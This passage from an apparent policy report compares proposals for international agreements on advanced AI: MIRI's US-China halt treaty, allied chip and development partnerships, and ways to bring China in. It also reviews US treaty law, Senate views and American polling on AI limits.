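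Under the agreement, a member with credible evidence of a superintelligence project could, as a last resort, sabotage it with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy the data centre by military force, even in a country that had not signed. The other members would promise not to retaliate. MIRI argues that spelling this out strengthens deterrence and makes abuse less likely. But a nuclear-armed state whose data centre had just been bombed might well retaliate anyway, and both governments would know that when they signed.

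A country could leave the agreement on 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to disable or hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines. A small country might comply, but a superpower leaving to build superintelligence almost certainly would not.

### The terms of the allied designs

The Secure Chips Agreement would regulate trade and leave each country to regulate its own developers. An international AI agency would set safety standards and check whether countries met them. Belfield thinks a country could not rely on a stockpile of chips, because they go out of date so quickly, and would have to keep qualifying for new ones. He would begin with a registry of the best chips, which could run on reports from only six companies, and then add audits and build security features into the chips. Members would cut off countries that stayed outside the agency only after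 these measures were in place.

The allied partnership would build frontier AI rather than restrain it. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies helped pay for an American-led project and received contracts and aircraft. The data centres would be in the United States. After a successful pilot, the partnership could absorb private companies' largest projects by getting priority access to the best chips.

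Belfield compares this plan with a purely private project and a purely American one, ranking it first on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement, and several assume that allies could restrain Washington. Yet allies could only object or leave, because they would have no vote. The US government didn't consult its allies when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

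O'Keefe would offer more to poorer countries. The members that gain most from AI would have to pay for benefits such as subsidised access to models, reserved computing power or cash. O'Keefe warns that a recipient might take the computers or model weights and then leave the agreement. Offering only online access would prevent this, because the provider could cut it off. But it would also make the recipient dependent on a foreign supplier, and American allies began to worry about that kind of dependence in June.

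### Opening a US-China text to other countries

MIRI sketches a gradual path to its treaty, which it presents as a possibility and not a recommendation:

- The two leaders make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
- Their officials set up secure lines of communication, report powerful systems to each other every year in confidence, and give notice of large training runs. Other countries begin making similar declarations on standard forms.
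- The two governments lead negotiations on limits and test ways to check them.
- The full agreement takes effect.

The incident channel belongs to the second step, but neither government has promised the annual reports or the notice of training runs.

Other countries would eventually have to join for the halt to work. MIRI estimates that a pause by the US alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US-Chinese pause would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. It expects most governments to sign once they understand the danger. Countries with no frontier developer would give up fairly little by joining. Members would get security and access to AI for permitted uses, while outsiders would lose access to chips and might face sanctions.

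The countries that make the chips would find the draft treaty much harder to accept. The Council would have to approve every sale of chipmaking machines between members, so Beijing could stop ASML from supplying a factory in South Korea. A French developer would need a Chinese inspector's permission for a medium-sized training run. The Council could also amend the treaty without any other member's consent. The draft allows the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea to be given a seat, which would answer some of these objections, but each new seat would add another veto.

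This path could also stall over Taiwan. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. MIRI suggests a similar arrangement for AI. China would have to tolerate a separate arrangement for an industry at the centre of its dispute with Washington, and Taiwan would have to admit inspectors from a body that Beijing helped to run.

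### Bringing China into an allied agreement

The allied designs could offer China chips and a say in the rules. Belfield points out that current export controls cut China off, while the Secure Chips Agreement would give it a way to regain access. He still thinks the agency would probably start without China, because of the general hostility between the US and China, Chinese anger at the controls and allied fears of espionage.

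As with a climate club, the offer would work only if complying ended the penalty. But Washington restricts chips mainly to limit China's military power, and China would still be a military rival even if it passed every safety check. The United States might have to supply it with chips because an international agency judged it compliant, which Congress would probably resist.

O'Keefe gives a different reason for admitting China. If China built an independent chip industry, it could ignore the club, which would be much weaker without China. In that case, China would get better terms by waiting until it had that industry. By Epoch AI's production estimates, the wait would be long, so an allied agreement could operate for years without China. Meanwhile, Chinese companies could keep publishing open-weight models.

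Belfield suggests that the allied partnership could tell Beijing when large training runs would take place and share edited results of safety tests, while keeping China out of the project. The partnership might eventually accept inspections, much as the United States and Russia did under their nuclear treaties. China would have to trust its reports, but would not have to join a group it regards as hostile.

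Negotiators could make either path easier by defining terms such as "large training run" and "serious incident" the same way in talks with allies and with China. A later treaty could then combine the work from both without starting again.

### What would bind the next president

A US president can make an international commitment in several ways.

| Form | Who approves it | What a later president inherits |
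|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present, then the president | A legal duty until the United States withdraws |
| Executive agreement backed by Congress | Majorities in both chambers, and the president | A legal duty, and usually a law that only Congress can repeal |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president | A legal duty that the next president can usually end after giving notice |
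| Political commitment | The president or senior officials | No legal duty |

A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators vote, which is more seats than either party has held since the 1960s. The Senate approved the New START nuclear treaty by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, but rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against.

Presidents have left ratified treaties without a Senate vote, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Donald Trump did with the INF Treaty in 2019. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to an earlier withdrawal without deciding whether a president needs the Senate's consent. The withdrawal terms may therefore matter as much as the legal form. A treaty that a president can leave after six months gives China less assurance than one that requires a year's notice and the shutdown of data centres.

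Presidents often use executive agreements to avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote, but this would be difficult for a halt. A 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that limits American armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. Lawyers could dispute whether a company's data centre counts as an armament, but Congress would probably have to act anyway, because a ban on private training runs would need a domestic law. MIRI cites as a precedent the Chemical Weapons Convention, for which Congress passed a separate law in 1998. It adds that the government might have to compensate owners for any chips it took.

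The allied designs need less from Congress at first. The Commerce Department could carry out much of the Secure Chips Agreement under existing export-control law, but the next administration could undo that work just as easily. Congress would have to fund O'Keefe's aid programmes and any government share of the allied partnership.

The US government considered the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme to be only a political commitment, and Trump abandoned it in 2018. The US-China statements on AI so far also seem to be political commitments, so the next president could ignore them without breaking international law.

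### Opinion in the Senate

In May 2026, just after the Beijing summit, Semafor reported three senators' views on AI talks with China. James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, supported them and hoped for "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, was not sure that China was "a trustworthy partner" and thought the talks would probably lead to intellectual property theft.

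These views did not follow party lines, which is mildly encouraging for a future treaty because ratification would need votes from both parties. But three senators are a tiny sample, and they were discussing a dialogue on keeping AI from non-state actors. Lankford's support for that dialogue does not show that he would vote to limit American companies. Meanwhile, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act would tighten chip controls.

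### What polls show

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64% said AI development was too fast and 8% too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

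Support for a complete halt is less clear. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under two-thirds of US adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

Answers also vary when a question mentions falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a September Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Change Research, 2026) reports an April survey in which most voters preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing the American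 lead.

Both of those questions were about the United States slowing down and did not mention China doing the same. An agreement that also slowed China might be more popular if people expected China to keep it, but many do not. America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned polling group, found that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements to limit AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. That poll dates from 2024 or earlier, and it measured trust, not support. Someone who distrusts China might still favour an agreement with strong inspections.

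Polls about relations with China in general are a poor guide to support for an AI agreement. Kafura (2026) reports in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* that more than half of Americans support cooperation and engagement with China, including a growing number of Republicans. YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a survey of 1,068 adult citizens from 18 to 22 May, found that 35% wanted a closer relationship with China and 15% a more distant one. But only 10% thought US companies should share AI research with Chinese companies, while 39% thought they should share medical research. Warmer feelings towards China evidently do not extend to sharing AI research, though a question about exchanging safety tests might get a different answer.

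The survey closest to the choice between negotiating with China and building a coalition of allies asked whom people would trust to manage and operate advanced AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) analysed answers from 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who picked some form of management, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or one between government and business. Yet 72% of the whole sample rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or more.

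People who cared more about monitoring AI were more likely to choose a multinational partnership. Each extra point on the ten-point scale raised the odds of choosing it over "none of the above" by about 23%. Concern about China had no clear effect on that choice, but it made people somewhat more likely to trust the US government or private companies. The survey did not specify which countries would belong to the partnership, so its supporters may have imagined a group like NATO or one that included China.

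None of these polls asked Americans whether to negotiate with China first or build a coalition first. A useful question would need to specify the limits, their equal application to both countries, and how inspectors would check them. In a related survey from 22 to 28 June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults how important it was for the United States to lead in AI and whether the United States or China was ahead.

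Evidence on this choice is much scarcer for China and the allied countries. Chinese polls would be hard to interpret because respondents may hesitate to contradict the government. The Standing Committee of China's legislature formally ratifies treaties, but Xi and the party leadership would make the decision. Public opinion could matter more in allied democracies. In the Netherlands and Japan, for example, important treaties need parliament's approval, and members would have to justify to their voters the cost to ASML or Japanese equipment makers.
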